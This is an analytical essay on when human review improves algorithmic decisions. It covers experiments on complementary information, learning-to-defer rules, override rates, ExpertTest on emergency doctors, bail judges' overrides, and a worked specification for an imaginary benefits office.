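*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, found that people missed a useful clue, a flickering face. They could have gained more from using it than from any other feature, and it was the feature the AI already used best. Seeing the AI's prediction only partly made up for missing it. People made more use than the AI did of whether the video showed someone with dark skin. The method counts this as information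 if it helps to predict which videos are fake, whether or not a reviewer should rely on it.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether people benefit more from an AI that has more to add. They asked 421 people to guess the prices of 12 houses from six features, then to guess again after seeing an AI's prediction. Two of the features had meaningless labels, so participants couldn't interpret them. One AI used all six features, and the other only the four that people could understand. The two were about equally accurate, but the six-feature AI had considerably more complementary information.

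That extra information made almost no difference. The first AI reduced people's average error by 6.2 percentage points and the second by 6.0. Guo and colleagues present this as support for their measure, but the difference was not statistically significant in their own test (p = 0.56). The gap was clear only among participants who also saw highlights marking where the AI's information was most likely to add to their own. Their error fell by 6.9 points with the first AI and 5.3 with the second.

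They also reanalysed data from 1,088 people who did four other tasks with AI advice. People's accuracy improved by about an eighth to just over a third of the complementary information the AI offered. The task with the smallest improvement wasn't the one where the AI offered the least.

All of these gaps concern people who underused a machine's information, but reviewers can also underuse their own. A caseworker who made all 100 phone calls but was willing to stop only 10 of the 25 suspicious claims would cut the expected cost from 30 to 24, whereas stopping all 25 would cut it to 15.

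### When the system can read the notes

The Glasgow-Blatchford score, which dates from 2000, uses nine inputs, so a doctor could easily know something it left out. When a system can process free text and images, reviewers have less information that it lacks.

Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, tested a machine learning model against nurses on 46,912 visits to six emergency departments in New York. Nurses predicted whether each patient would be admitted and were right 81.6% of the time. The model, which used the nurses' notes and urgency ratings as well as vital signs and medical history, was right 86.7% of the time. Adding the nurse's prediction as an extra vote lowered accuracy slightly, to 86.2%.

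They conclude that the nurses' predictions added no value, but a vote is a crude test of that. In the example with X and U, an equal average of the expert and the algorithm was also slightly worse than the algorithm alone, even though the expert had something to add. The nurses could also answer only yes or no, so they could not show how sure they were. Still, they plausibly had little left to contribute, because much of what they had noticed was already in their notes. The hospital could perhaps do without the nurse's prediction, but somebody would still have to examine the patient and record the findings for the model.

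Language models have since done well on similar material. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Science*, compared one with attending physicians on 76 real cases from a Boston emergency department, using unstructured health records. Two doctors judged the diagnoses at three stages of each patient's visit without knowing which came from the model, according to the medical publisher JMIR. The model did better than the physicians, but Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey stressed in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to offer a second opinion, not to manage a patient in real time. Brodeur and colleagues noted that doctors also rely on scans and bedside examinations, according to EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning*.

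In a Lithuanian study reported in EUSEM's *Doctors and nurses are better than AI at triaging patients* (2025), hospital staff were better than AI at deciding which emergency patients were most urgent. Such an advantage can disappear with the next model if it comes from interpreting the same facts more skilfully. A doctor who can see that a patient is grey and sweating has a more durable advantage, though a camera could give the system the same information.

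*The Value of Context* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect the reviewer's private information to matter less as systems take in more. It compares an algorithm that uses many standard facts with a human evaluator who uses fewer but will consider unusual ones. As the number of possible facts grows, the expected benefit of being able to raise an unusual one shrinks towards zero. Under fairly mild conditions, if the algorithm covers 90% of the facts and the human 10%, people should prefer the algorithm once there are at least 14 facts in total. But these results average over all the ways facts might relate to outcomes. A hospital that already knows blood thinners cause severe bleeding has no reason to rely on that average. It can have a doctor ask about them or add the question to the system.

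An automated system may be able to ask the question itself. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. An earlier version of the paper reports that the AI's interviews drew out more information relevant to hiring, and that they led to 18% more job starts and a 17% rise in the number still employed after 30 days. Since the last two figures are similar, the extra recruits seem to have stayed at about the same rate as the others.

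If this carried over to the benefits office, an automated call could separate the 25 suspicious claims from the other 75, and the caseworker's advantage would disappear. But it might not, because a job applicant has good reason to talk freely, while a claimant who suspects the call is about fraud may hang up, whether the caller is a machine or a caseworker.

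## How does a designer specify what the reviewer adds?

A phone call helps the benefits office only if the caseworker has time to make it, knows what to ask and can act on the answer. Before the review step begins, a designer can write down how these conditions will be met and how many decisions they expect the review to improve.

Requiring a person to review each case may not have achieved much in Michigan. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency had required trained staff to review every potential fraud case since August 2015, and a court settlement made this a formal commitment. But the claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* alleged that these staff used no more discretion than MiDAS had.

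The settlement also commits the agency to collecting wage records that show which week the wages belong to. This term probably did more for accuracy, because even a well-trained examiner could not have worked out the true weeks from the quarterly totals the agency used before.

### A specification for the benefits office

The table lists eight things a designer could specify and fills them in for the imaginary office. It also shows how many of them the instruction "a caseworker approves each flag" specifies.

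| Item | "A caseworker approves each flag" | A fuller specification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected error | Not stated | The model assumes that people earned their wages in the month the employer paid them |
| Evidence the system lacks | Not stated | Payslips, and phone calls to the claimant and employer |
| Question | "Approve?" | "In which weeks did the claimant earn these wages, and did they claim benefits for any of those weeks?" |
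| Actions allowed | Approve; perhaps refuse | Suspend, keep paying, hold the case for a week, or correct the wage record, all without a manager's approval |
| Time and training | Not stated | 40 minutes per file; two days' training on payroll records |
| Cases sent | All 1,000 flags | The 400 flags the model is least sure of, plus a random 60 of the rest for a fuller check |
| Predicted change | None | Wrong decisions on flagged claims fall from 200 a month to about 110 |
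| Result that ends or changes the step | None | Redesign it if caseworkers catch fewer than half of the wrong flags among seeded cases; end it if fewer than 12% of the flags the model is least sure of are wrong |

The list combines ideas from several fields. Crootof and colleagues want policymakers to state the person's purpose, and Alur, Guo and their colleagues explain why the reviewer's evidence matters in their research on complementary information. The prediction and the stopping rule are based on Green's demand for proof that oversight works. An office could use the same list for an accountability role, but instead of fewer errors it would predict, for example, how many claimants can say afterwards which wage record led to the suspension.

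Michigan's unemployment appeals suggest how much difference new evidence can make. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or modified 41% of the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's decisions in the cases they heard, and the agency noted that hearings often brought out facts it had not seen. That figure covers all kinds of cases, and people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't.

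The wording of the reviewer's question can decide the outcome. The Michigan newspaper Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin, whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, while her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud, and she needed a year and a half to clear her name. A reviewer asked whether the records matched would have said no, but one asked whether she had reported less than she earned could have added up two weeks of pay and found that the totals agreed.

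The questionnaire Michigan sent to claimants was no better at bringing out such facts. Michigan Public (2015) reported that people had to choose from fixed answers and had no real room to explain. Claimants said the form also omitted the agency's reasons for suspecting them. Even a conscientious examiner would have learned little from a completed form.

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify review steps by what the person's answer can change, using a route planner as an example. A driver who can only accept or reject one route can stop the process but not change the route. A driver who picks from several routes makes one real choice at the end. A driver who gives input on destination, timing and stops during planning can shape the whole result. The caseworkers in the fuller specification have some of this power, because they can correct a wage record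 and have the model score the claim again.

Chiodo and colleagues note that a reviewer who has to replace a bad output, rather than just reject it, must be as good at the original task as the machine. Being able to hold a case for a week helps a caseworker who can tell that something is wrong but doesn't yet know the right answer. Chiodo and colleagues also list too little time, training or power among the ways review can fail, and a reviewer can't fix any of these by trying harder.

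### How many mistakes will review remove?

To predict the change in outcomes, the designer needs three rates: the share of the system's outputs that are wrong (e), the catch rate (h) and the false override rate (f). The reviewer corrects a share h of the wrong outputs, which removes e·h mistakes per decision. The reviewer also spoils a share f of the right outputs, which adds (1 − e)·f mistakes. Therefore

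net gain per decision = e·h − (1 − e)·f

In the original benefits example, e was 20%, h was 60% and f was 5%. The formula gives a gain of 0.08 per decision, or 80 fewer mistakes per 1,000 flags.

The next table shows what a more cautious reviewer, who catches 40% of mistakes and spoils 2% of correct outputs, would do to 1,000 decisions.

| System's error rate | Mistakes fixed | Mistakes made | Net effect |
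| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 64 fewer mistakes |
| 5% | 20 | 19 | 1 fewer mistake |
| 1% | 4 | About 20 | About 16 more mistakes |

This reviewer breaks even when the system's error rate is f/(h + f), or about 4.8%. Below that rate, the review does more harm than good, even though the reviewer is no worse than before. The benefits caseworkers catch more mistakes but also spoil more correct outputs, and they break even at 7.7%. If a new model reduced the share of wrong flags from 20% to 5%, the office would have to improve the review step or drop it.

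In reality, h and f may change as the system improves. A better model may leave only the mistakes that are hardest to spot, which would lower the catch rate and raise the break-even point further.

The error rate in the formula has to be the rate among the cases people review. The caseworkers see only the claims that the benefits model flags, and 20% of those flags are wrong. The model scores 10,000 claims and produces 200 wrong flags, so its vendor could truthfully report that it wrongly flags only 2% of claims, but putting 2% into the formula would suggest that the caseworkers do harm.

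Small errors in estimating f also matter. With an error rate of 5% and a catch rate of 40%, the cautious reviewer removes one mistake per 1,000 decisions if f is 2%, but adds about nine if f is 3%. An office would need to observe its reviewers on roughly 750 correct outputs to estimate a 2% rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. A pilot with 50 cases would be too small to distinguish a useful reviewer from a harmful one at that error rate.

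### When mistakes have different costs

Counting mistakes treats a wrongful suspension and an overpayment as equally bad. To drop that assumption, let a be the cost of a system mistake that the reviewer could have fixed, b the cost of a mistake the reviewer introduces, and r the cost of one review:

net gain per decision = e·h·a − (1 − e)·f·b − r

Suppose the office thinks a wrongful suspension is as bad as losing $600 and a wrongly continued payment is as bad as losing $300. A review takes 40 minutes at $45 an hour, so it costs $30. With the original rates, reviewing a flag prevents $72 of harm on average and causes $12, for a net gain of $30 after labour. If the office thought a wrongful suspension was only as bad as losing $300, each review would lose $6 on average, even though it would still reduce the number of mistakes.

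A very accurate system can also be worth reviewing if some mistakes are much worse than others. At a 1% error rate, the cautious reviewer introduces about five times as many mistakes as they fix. Before counting labour, the review is still worthwhile if each mistake they fix is more than five times as bad as each one they introduce. This could be true when, for example, the reviewer is checking for drug doses that could kill a patient and a false alarm causes only a short delay.

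### Which cases should go to a person?

An office can also apply the formula to a single flag, replacing e with the chance that the flag is wrong. With the costs above and the caseworkers' usual rates, a review is worth its $30 if this chance is more than 12%.

Suppose the model's confidence scores divide the 1,000 flags into 400 doubtful ones, of which 170 are wrong, and 600 confident ones, of which 30 are wrong. Caseworkers who review only the doubtful flags fix 102 mistakes and introduce about 12. The office ends up with about 110 wrong decisions, compared with 120 when caseworkers review everything, and spends 40% as much on labour. Also reviewing the 600 confident flags would fix 18 mistakes but introduce about 29.

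The other suspensions take effect without review, which the law may not allow. An agency that must review every case can still use the scores to decide which files get 40 minutes and which get 10.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the idea of sending people the cases a model is unsure about to work by Chow in 1957. In the simplest version, passing a case to a person carries a fixed penalty. If that penalty is a tenth of the penalty for a mistake, the system should decide a case itself only when it is at least 90% sure. Designers can ask a language model the same question several times and treat agreement between the answers as a sign of confidence, although a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

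A confidence threshold ignores whether the person would do better. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide these cases despite its uncertainty. Similarly, if the doctor is biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should pass on fewer of that group's cases. Madras and colleagues called their alternative "learning to defer". The system learns to predict whether it or the person would make the worse mistake on each case, and passes the case on if the person's expected loss is lower. They proved that this is equivalent to the older threshold approach if the person's expected loss is the same for every case.

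Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train a system to decide when to defer to an expert, using examples of the expert's decisions. When all mistakes are equally bad and consulting the expert carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. They also showed why it can help to train the model and the deferral rule together. A simple model fitted to every kind of case may handle none of them well, but if the expert is reliable on one group of cases, joint training can fit the model to the others.

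Most learned deferral rules come from a fixed set of past cases, according to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026). But a reviewer's reliability can change within hours. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared about 83% of healthy patients in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. If the benefits caseworkers' false override rate rose by a similar amount, from 5% to 15%, reviewing all 1,000 flags would introduce as many mistakes as it fixed.

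Their remedy is a deferral rule based partly on whether the expert's recent answers were right. In tests on image recognition, chest X-rays and hate speech, it outperformed rules that ignored time, though the experts were all simulated. A benefits office may not find out for weeks whether a caseworker was right, so it might do better to limit how many files each person reviews in a row.

Reviewers also have limited capacity. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system should defer only if the expected cost of its own mistake exceeds the full cost of adding a case to the queue, including the delay to later cases. If a backlog in the benefits office added $15 of delay costs to each review, the cut-off would rise from 12% to 16%.

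Saketos and colleagues also deal with a version of the selective labels problem. In their setting, the system gets feedback on its answer only if it sends the case to an expert. If it overestimates its accuracy on some type of case early on, it stops sending those cases and never gets the feedback that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore starts with a deliberately low estimate of its own accuracy and defers more cases until it has enough evidence. They assume that this accuracy stays constant and that experts are always right, but a benefits office can't count on either.

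This is why the specification includes a random sample of the 600 confident flags, which would otherwise all go unreviewed. If 5% of the confident flags are wrong, a sample of 60 should contain about three mistakes. If it contains 12, something has probably changed, such as a payroll company's file format, and the office should lower its confidence in the model and send more flags to caseworkers. The sample needs a more thorough check than an ordinary review, perhaps with a supervisor obtaining every payslip, because caseworkers who catch 60% of mistakes would make the model look better than it is.

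### Should the reviewer judge first?

A designer can show the reviewer the system's output straight away or ask for the reviewer's own judgement first. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) reviews experiments suggesting that people follow a recommendation more closely if they see it at the start.

Whether that is a problem depends on which is more accurate, the reviewer or the system. Following the system more closely helps a reviewer who has little information beyond what the system uses, but it can waste the knowledge of one who has just spoken to the claimant. Judging first also leaves a record of reviewers' unaided judgments, which Guo and colleagues' method for measuring complementary information requires. But it takes longer, and the reviewer can't use the system's output to decide where to look.

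In the benefits office, hiding the model's score wouldn't be enough, because caseworkers who receive only flagged claims would still know that the model had flagged each one. The office could mix in unflagged claims. Adding 100 a month would cost $3,000 at $30 each and might also uncover ineligible claimants the model had missed. It would be cheaper to ask caseworkers only which weeks the wages belong to, which they can answer without first deciding whether to trust the flag.

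### When a recommendation becomes the default

A recommendation can influence people even if it contains no new information. McLaughlin and Spiess model a decision-maker who faces an extra personal penalty for departing from a recommendation and being wrong. A judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice may fear the reaction if the defendant then commits a crime. Jailing someone who would have behaved well is safer for the judge, because nobody sees what that person would have done. McLaughlin and Spiess also offer a psychological explanation: people may treat the recommended action as their reference point and feel losses relative to it more strongly than gains.

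The effect is easy to calculate for the benefits office. If a wrongful suspension costs a and a wrongly continued payment costs b, a caseworker who shares the office's priorities should suspend payments when the claimant's chance of being ineligible is above

a / (a + b)

With costs of $600 and $300, the threshold is two-thirds. If the caseworker also expects blame for dismissing a correct flag, and minds this as much as a further $300 loss, the threshold falls to 600/1,200, or one-half. A claimant with a 60% chance of being ineligible then loses their payments, although they should keep them by the office's own standards.

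In this model, a recommendation can lead to worse decisions than no recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a fixed penalty for any departure from the recommendation, even a correct one, which may lead someone to follow a recommendation they know is wrong. CSG's plan to require a manager's approval for every disagreement with the software would have created such a penalty in Michigan. The fuller specification avoids it by letting caseworkers suspend or continue payments without approval.

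Another remedy is for the system to make recommendations less often, or to withhold them when its confidence is low. The benefits office could send the 400 doubtful files to caseworkers with the instruction "check these wages" and no proposal to suspend. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a well-designed system with a neutral option can do at least as well as the person alone or the machine alone, whichever is better. The proof assumes that the neutral option carries no extra blame and that people interpret the advice correctly.

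McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) later tested several kinds of algorithmic advice in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*. They asked 1,083 participants to make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions each. Participants knew which job an applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. The best possible use of either fact alone would give the right answer 76% of the time. All the engineering applicants were good, but only 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants were.

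| Advice | Correct decisions | Departures from the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69.5% | – |
| The algorithm's best guess for all applicants | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| The best guess for all applicants, withheld in doubtful cases | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| The best guess for sales and communications applicants only | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| The best guess for sales and communications applicants only, withheld in doubtful cases | 80.1% | 28.2% |

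The most successful algorithm left engineers out of its calculations, on the assumption that participants would hire them anyway. This changed its recommendation for only one of the five personality types. On its own, it predicted less accurately than the standard algorithm, and people overrode it more often, but they made better decisions with it. Withholding advice in doubtful cases helped with the standard algorithm but made no clear difference with the one that left out engineers. A perfectly rational participant would have done best with a version that both left out engineers and withheld doubtful advice, so some people may have found that version too complicated.

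McLaughlin and Spiess could design this advice because they knew exactly what their participants knew. A benefits office would have to find out which cases its caseworkers get wrong without advice. If caseworkers are more likely to follow advice on those cases, the office should train its algorithm to correct those mistakes, not just to predict who is eligible. That training requires a record of decisions caseworkers made before they saw any advice.

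## What can past records show about whether review helps?

The easiest figure to extract from an organisation's records is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, but it doesn't show whether those changes were correct. Suppose the caseworkers in the benefits office confirm 990 of the month's 1,000 flags. The model may have made only 10 mistakes, all of which the caseworkers caught. Or it may have made its usual 200, and the caseworkers dismissed 10 flags at random. On average, 2 of those 10 would have been wrong and 8 right, so the office would make 206 wrong decisions, six more than with no reviewers. The override rate is 1% in both cases.

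The override rate is more useful if the office also knows how often the model is wrong, because each override corrects at most one mistake. If the model made 200 wrong flags and reviewers overrode it 10 times, they caught at most 5% of those mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, recommends comparing the two rates and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. That is fair only for a long record. If 1% of outputs are wrong, even a perfect reviewer has a 61% chance of finding nothing to correct in 50 cases, and a 5% chance in 300.

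Frequent overrides show that reviewers are active, but not that they improve decisions. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, review helps only when more than half of the overrides are right. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reading individual cases as well as counting corrections.

An overall override rate can also hide differences in how carefully people review each kind of recommendation. The findings on automated recruitment from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describe hiring managers who weighed up the scores, profiles and answers of successful candidates but clicked through the rejections of low-scoring ones. An employer should calculate the override rate separately for each kind of recommendation.

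### What should the log contain?

The table shows what the benefits office could record about a single claim.

| Entry | Example | What it helps to establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system's output | Flagged, 71% confidence | What the caseworker was responding to |
| The reviewer's view before seeing the output | Keep paying | What the caseworker would have done alone |
| The decision after seeing it | Suspend | Whether the output changed the caseworker's mind |
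| Reason | "Wage record shows earnings in March" | Whether the caseworker found a new fact or repeated the model's |
| Time spent | 3 minutes | Whether there was time to check the file |
| Later outcome | Payslip shows the work was in January | Whether the decision was right |

In the ICO's audit guidance, *Human review* asks organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. A log of overrides alone leaves out the mistakes that reviewers confirmed. In the original benefits example, it would leave out all 80 wrong flags that caseworkers missed.

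The reviewer's first view matters because their final decision may not reflect their own opinion. The economist Albright (2025) studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to judges facing less blame for a mistake if the algorithm recommended it.

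Suppose caseworkers initially want to keep paying 150 flagged claimants, but after seeing the flags they continue only 40 of those payments. If payslips later show that 80 of the other 110 claimants were eligible, the caseworkers had plenty to add but changed their decisions because of the flags. The override rate of 4% would make it look as if they had little to add.

The time spent on a file is weaker evidence. If a file takes 40 minutes to read and a caseworker confirms the decision in 15 seconds, they haven't read it. But a recorded time of 40 minutes doesn't show that they did, because they may have left the file open during a break.

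### Testing whether experts know something extra

An analyst can use records of past decisions and outcomes to test whether reviewers have information that the system lacks. Alur and colleagues designed a test for this, called ExpertTest. Comparing the accuracy of reviewers and the system isn't enough, because an expert can forecast worse than an algorithm and still have information it lacks, as in the example with X and U.

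The test starts from the assumption that the expert has nothing to add. In symbols, this null hypothesis is

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

where Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the expert's decision and X is everything the system uses. It means that among cases with the same inputs, the expert's decision is independent of the outcome. If two claimants look identical to the benefits model, knowing which one the caseworker suspended would be no help in guessing which one was ineligible.

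The test has four steps:

1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the expert's mistakes in those pairs. (An analyst can use another measure of loss, such as squared error.)
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two decisions but leave the outcomes where they are. Then count the mistakes again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and work out how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

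If the expert knows nothing extra, chance determines which of two identical cases got which decision, so the shuffled records should look much like the real one. If shuffling nearly always adds mistakes, the expert was probably using information outside X.

Most pairs make no difference to the result, because a pair is informative only if the two claimants received different decisions and had different outcomes. If a caseworker suspended both claimants, swapping the two decisions changes nothing. The same is true if both claimants turned out to be eligible.

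Suppose the office finds ten informative pairs, and in nine of them the caseworker suspended the ineligible claimant and kept paying the eligible one. Ten coin tosses can come out in 1,024 ways, of which one gets all ten pairs right and ten get exactly nine right. The probability of doing at least as well as the caseworker by chance is therefore 11/1,024, or about 1.1%. (ExpertTest settles ties by a further coin toss, which lowers its figure to about 0.6%.) If the caseworker had got eight pairs right, the probability would be 56/1,024, or about 5.5%, which is much less convincing.

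### What emergency doctors knew

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding who came to three hospitals in one health system between 2014 and 2018. The patients' doctors had access to more information than the nine inputs of the Glasgow-Blatchford score. Admission counted as the right decision if a patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and came back within 30 days with more bleeding.

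| Pairs compared | Informative pairs | Informative pairs the doctors had the right way round | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 13 | 12 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 23 | 21 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 42 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 70 | 66 | below 0.001 |

All the pairs matched exactly except 265 in the last row. With 1,000 pairs, the chance of doing at least as well as the doctors by tossing coins is about one in 18 billion. The published p-values go no lower than 0.001 only because Alur and colleagues shuffled the data 1,000 times. The method needs many records, since only six of the 100 pairs in the first row were informative, too few for a firm conclusion.

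The result doesn't depend on how much worse it is to send a sick patient home than to admit a healthy one, because each swap that changes the number of mistakes either adds one of each kind or removes one of each kind.

### Extra knowledge may not mean better decisions

Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the doctors had useful information, but not that their decisions were better than decisions based on the score alone. Admitting every patient with a score above 1 would have been right more often than the doctors were. A doctor who admits nearly everyone can choose the few discharges well enough to pass the test and still admit many people who should be at home.

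In the benefits office, the test could similarly show that caseworkers recognise some wrong flags, even if their overrides introduce more mistakes than they fix.

Extra information is also worth nothing if it can't change the decision, as in the phone-call example. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) measured how often this happens.

They used an image model and the opinions of five radiologists, who had looked for five conditions in 500 chest X-rays, giving 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. When a missed disease and a false alarm were equally bad, the radiologists' opinions in all 25 combinations tended to be worth most on the images where they improved the model's forecast most. When a false alarm was five times as bad as a missed disease, treatment made sense only if the chance of disease was above five-sixths, and a radiologist's opinion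 rarely moved the estimate across that threshold. In 18 of the 25 combinations, the estimated value of the opinions was zero on every image.

This affects which cases an organisation should send to reviewers. With equal costs and enough radiologists to review a tenth of the images, choosing images by the expected value of the radiologist's opinion produced almost twice the gain of choosing those where it would add most to the forecast. But the "right" answer for each image was the majority view of the other four radiologists, so a radiologist who spotted something the others had missed would have counted as wrong.

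### How good are judges' overrides?

To find out whether overrides improve decisions, an analyst needs to know what would have happened without them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated this for 62 bail judges who decided 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant and recommended release or detention, and the judges could override it for any reason. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

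By law, these judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. A strict judge can have a low misconduct rate just by releasing few people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

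Selective labels cause a problem here. The judge and the algorithm might agree on 70 of those 80 people. The other ten on the algorithm's list were in jail, so nobody knows whether they would have come back to court.

Other judges' decisions help to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The court assigned judges almost at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place, so different judges saw similar defendants but released different shares of them. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who released 80% saw misconduct in 12% of those they released, and judges who released 90% saw it in 13%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14% if the court released everybody below that score. Angelova and colleagues repeated this for a range of scores and compared every judge with the resulting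 curve.

Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, although this figure has a standard error of 14 points. Angelova and colleagues reported the same 90/10 split in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025.

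The estimates for individual judges are noisy, so the 90% is an estimate for the whole group. But the differences seem to last. Judges whose estimated misconduct rate was one point worse than the algorithm's in the first half of their cases were, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. To find out why, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups. They counted a judge as high-skill if they estimated a less than 90% chance that the judge was worse than the algorithm. This definition is generous, since it includes a judge with an 80% chance of being worse. Even so, the high-skill group reduced misconduct by 1.5 points on average, while the other group raised it by 3.5.

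Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records, so a judge's override rate didn't indicate which group they belonged to. Experience, political affiliation and having a law degree didn't predict skill either, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

The high-skill judges seem to differ from the others mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each judge's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The two groups' predicted decisions would have led to almost identical misconduct rates. The high-skill judges' actual decisions were better than their predicted ones, so whatever else they considered helped them, while the other judges' actual decisions were worse than predicted.

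In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, and less on race. They also set cash bail less often and ordered treatment or supervision more often.

Low-skill judges overreacted to irrelevant news. After they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. High-skill judges showed no detectable reaction.

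These judges had little chance to learn about a defendant. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked questions. The result is therefore weak evidence about a caseworker who has 40 minutes and can make phone calls. It is better evidence about reviewers who get a score, a page of background and permission to disagree, an arrangement many organisations could be tempted to settle for.

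### When are two cases really alike?

ExpertTest depends on pairing cases with nearly the same model inputs. If a caseworker suspends a claimant with three mismatched wage records and keeps paying one with a single mismatch, the model could have made the same distinction. Pairing those two claimants would credit the caseworker for information the model already had.

Alur and colleagues prove a limit on how often their test will wrongly credit an expert with extra knowledge, but small differences within pairs can add up and weaken that limit. With 100 pairs that match exactly, the limit is close to whatever level the analyst chooses, such as 5%. If the pairs differ just enough to make the true odds of a swap 51 to 49 instead of even, the limit can rise by up to 63 percentage points. The actual risk may be much lower, but the proof no longer rules out a high one.

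Exact matches are common with nine simple inputs but almost impossible if a system reads whole case files, since no two letters from claimants are the same. An analyst can instead pair cases that received the same score. Alur and colleagues tried this with the hospital data and got similar results: the doctors ordered 71 of 76 informative pairs correctly. But passing this version of the test doesn't show that a caseworker has new facts, because they could pass by reading the same file more carefully than the model did.

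Pooling records from several workplaces can mislead an analyst even when the inputs match perfectly. Suppose one hospital has sicker patients than another and, out of habit, admits more people. If each pair contains one patient from each hospital, the doctors will tend to have admitted the sicker patient, even if none of them examined anybody. Pairing patients within the same hospital would avoid this, but would produce fewer pairs.

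### Whose outcomes are missing?

ExpertTest also assumes that the analyst can see every outcome and that the expert's decision doesn't affect the outcome. Admitting a patient could make an urgent procedure more likely because a specialist is nearby, and the procedure would then count as evidence that the patient needed admission. Alur and colleagues think this problem is limited in their data, because emergency doctors decided whether to admit patients and a specialist usually decided separately on treatment.

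However, the data covered readmissions only within the same health system. A patient who went home, bled again and went to a different hospital would appear to have been correctly discharged. Such cases would make the doctors seem more skilful than they were, but there may not have been many, since the system was the main one in the region.

In the bail study, the missing outcomes could have changed the conclusion. Without using the near-random assignment of judges, Angelova and colleagues could say only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The 98% figure assumes that none of the detained defendants would have misbehaved if released, which is the best case for the algorithm, and the 0% figure assumes that all of them would have.

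The 90% estimate therefore relies on the line drawn through the judges' results. As a check, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each score and assumed the best or the worst about everyone still in jail. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The check worked because some judges had released nearly everybody with a low score, which left few outcomes to guess.

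A benefits office could prepare for such an analysis by assigning files to caseworkers at random, which costs almost nothing. It can also recover missing outcomes more easily than the court can. An auditor can often establish from payslips whether a suspended claimant was eligible, whereas nobody can find out whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. Auditing a random sample of suspensions would fill in many of the outcomes that the ordinary records omit.

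### Who decides what counts as a mistake?

A judge who releases a risky defendant so that the defendant can look after her children makes a mistake by the bail study's standard, though the decision may be good by another. Angelova and colleagues defend their standard by arguing that the law forbade these judges to pursue any other aim. They point out that the method would be harder to apply to sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims.

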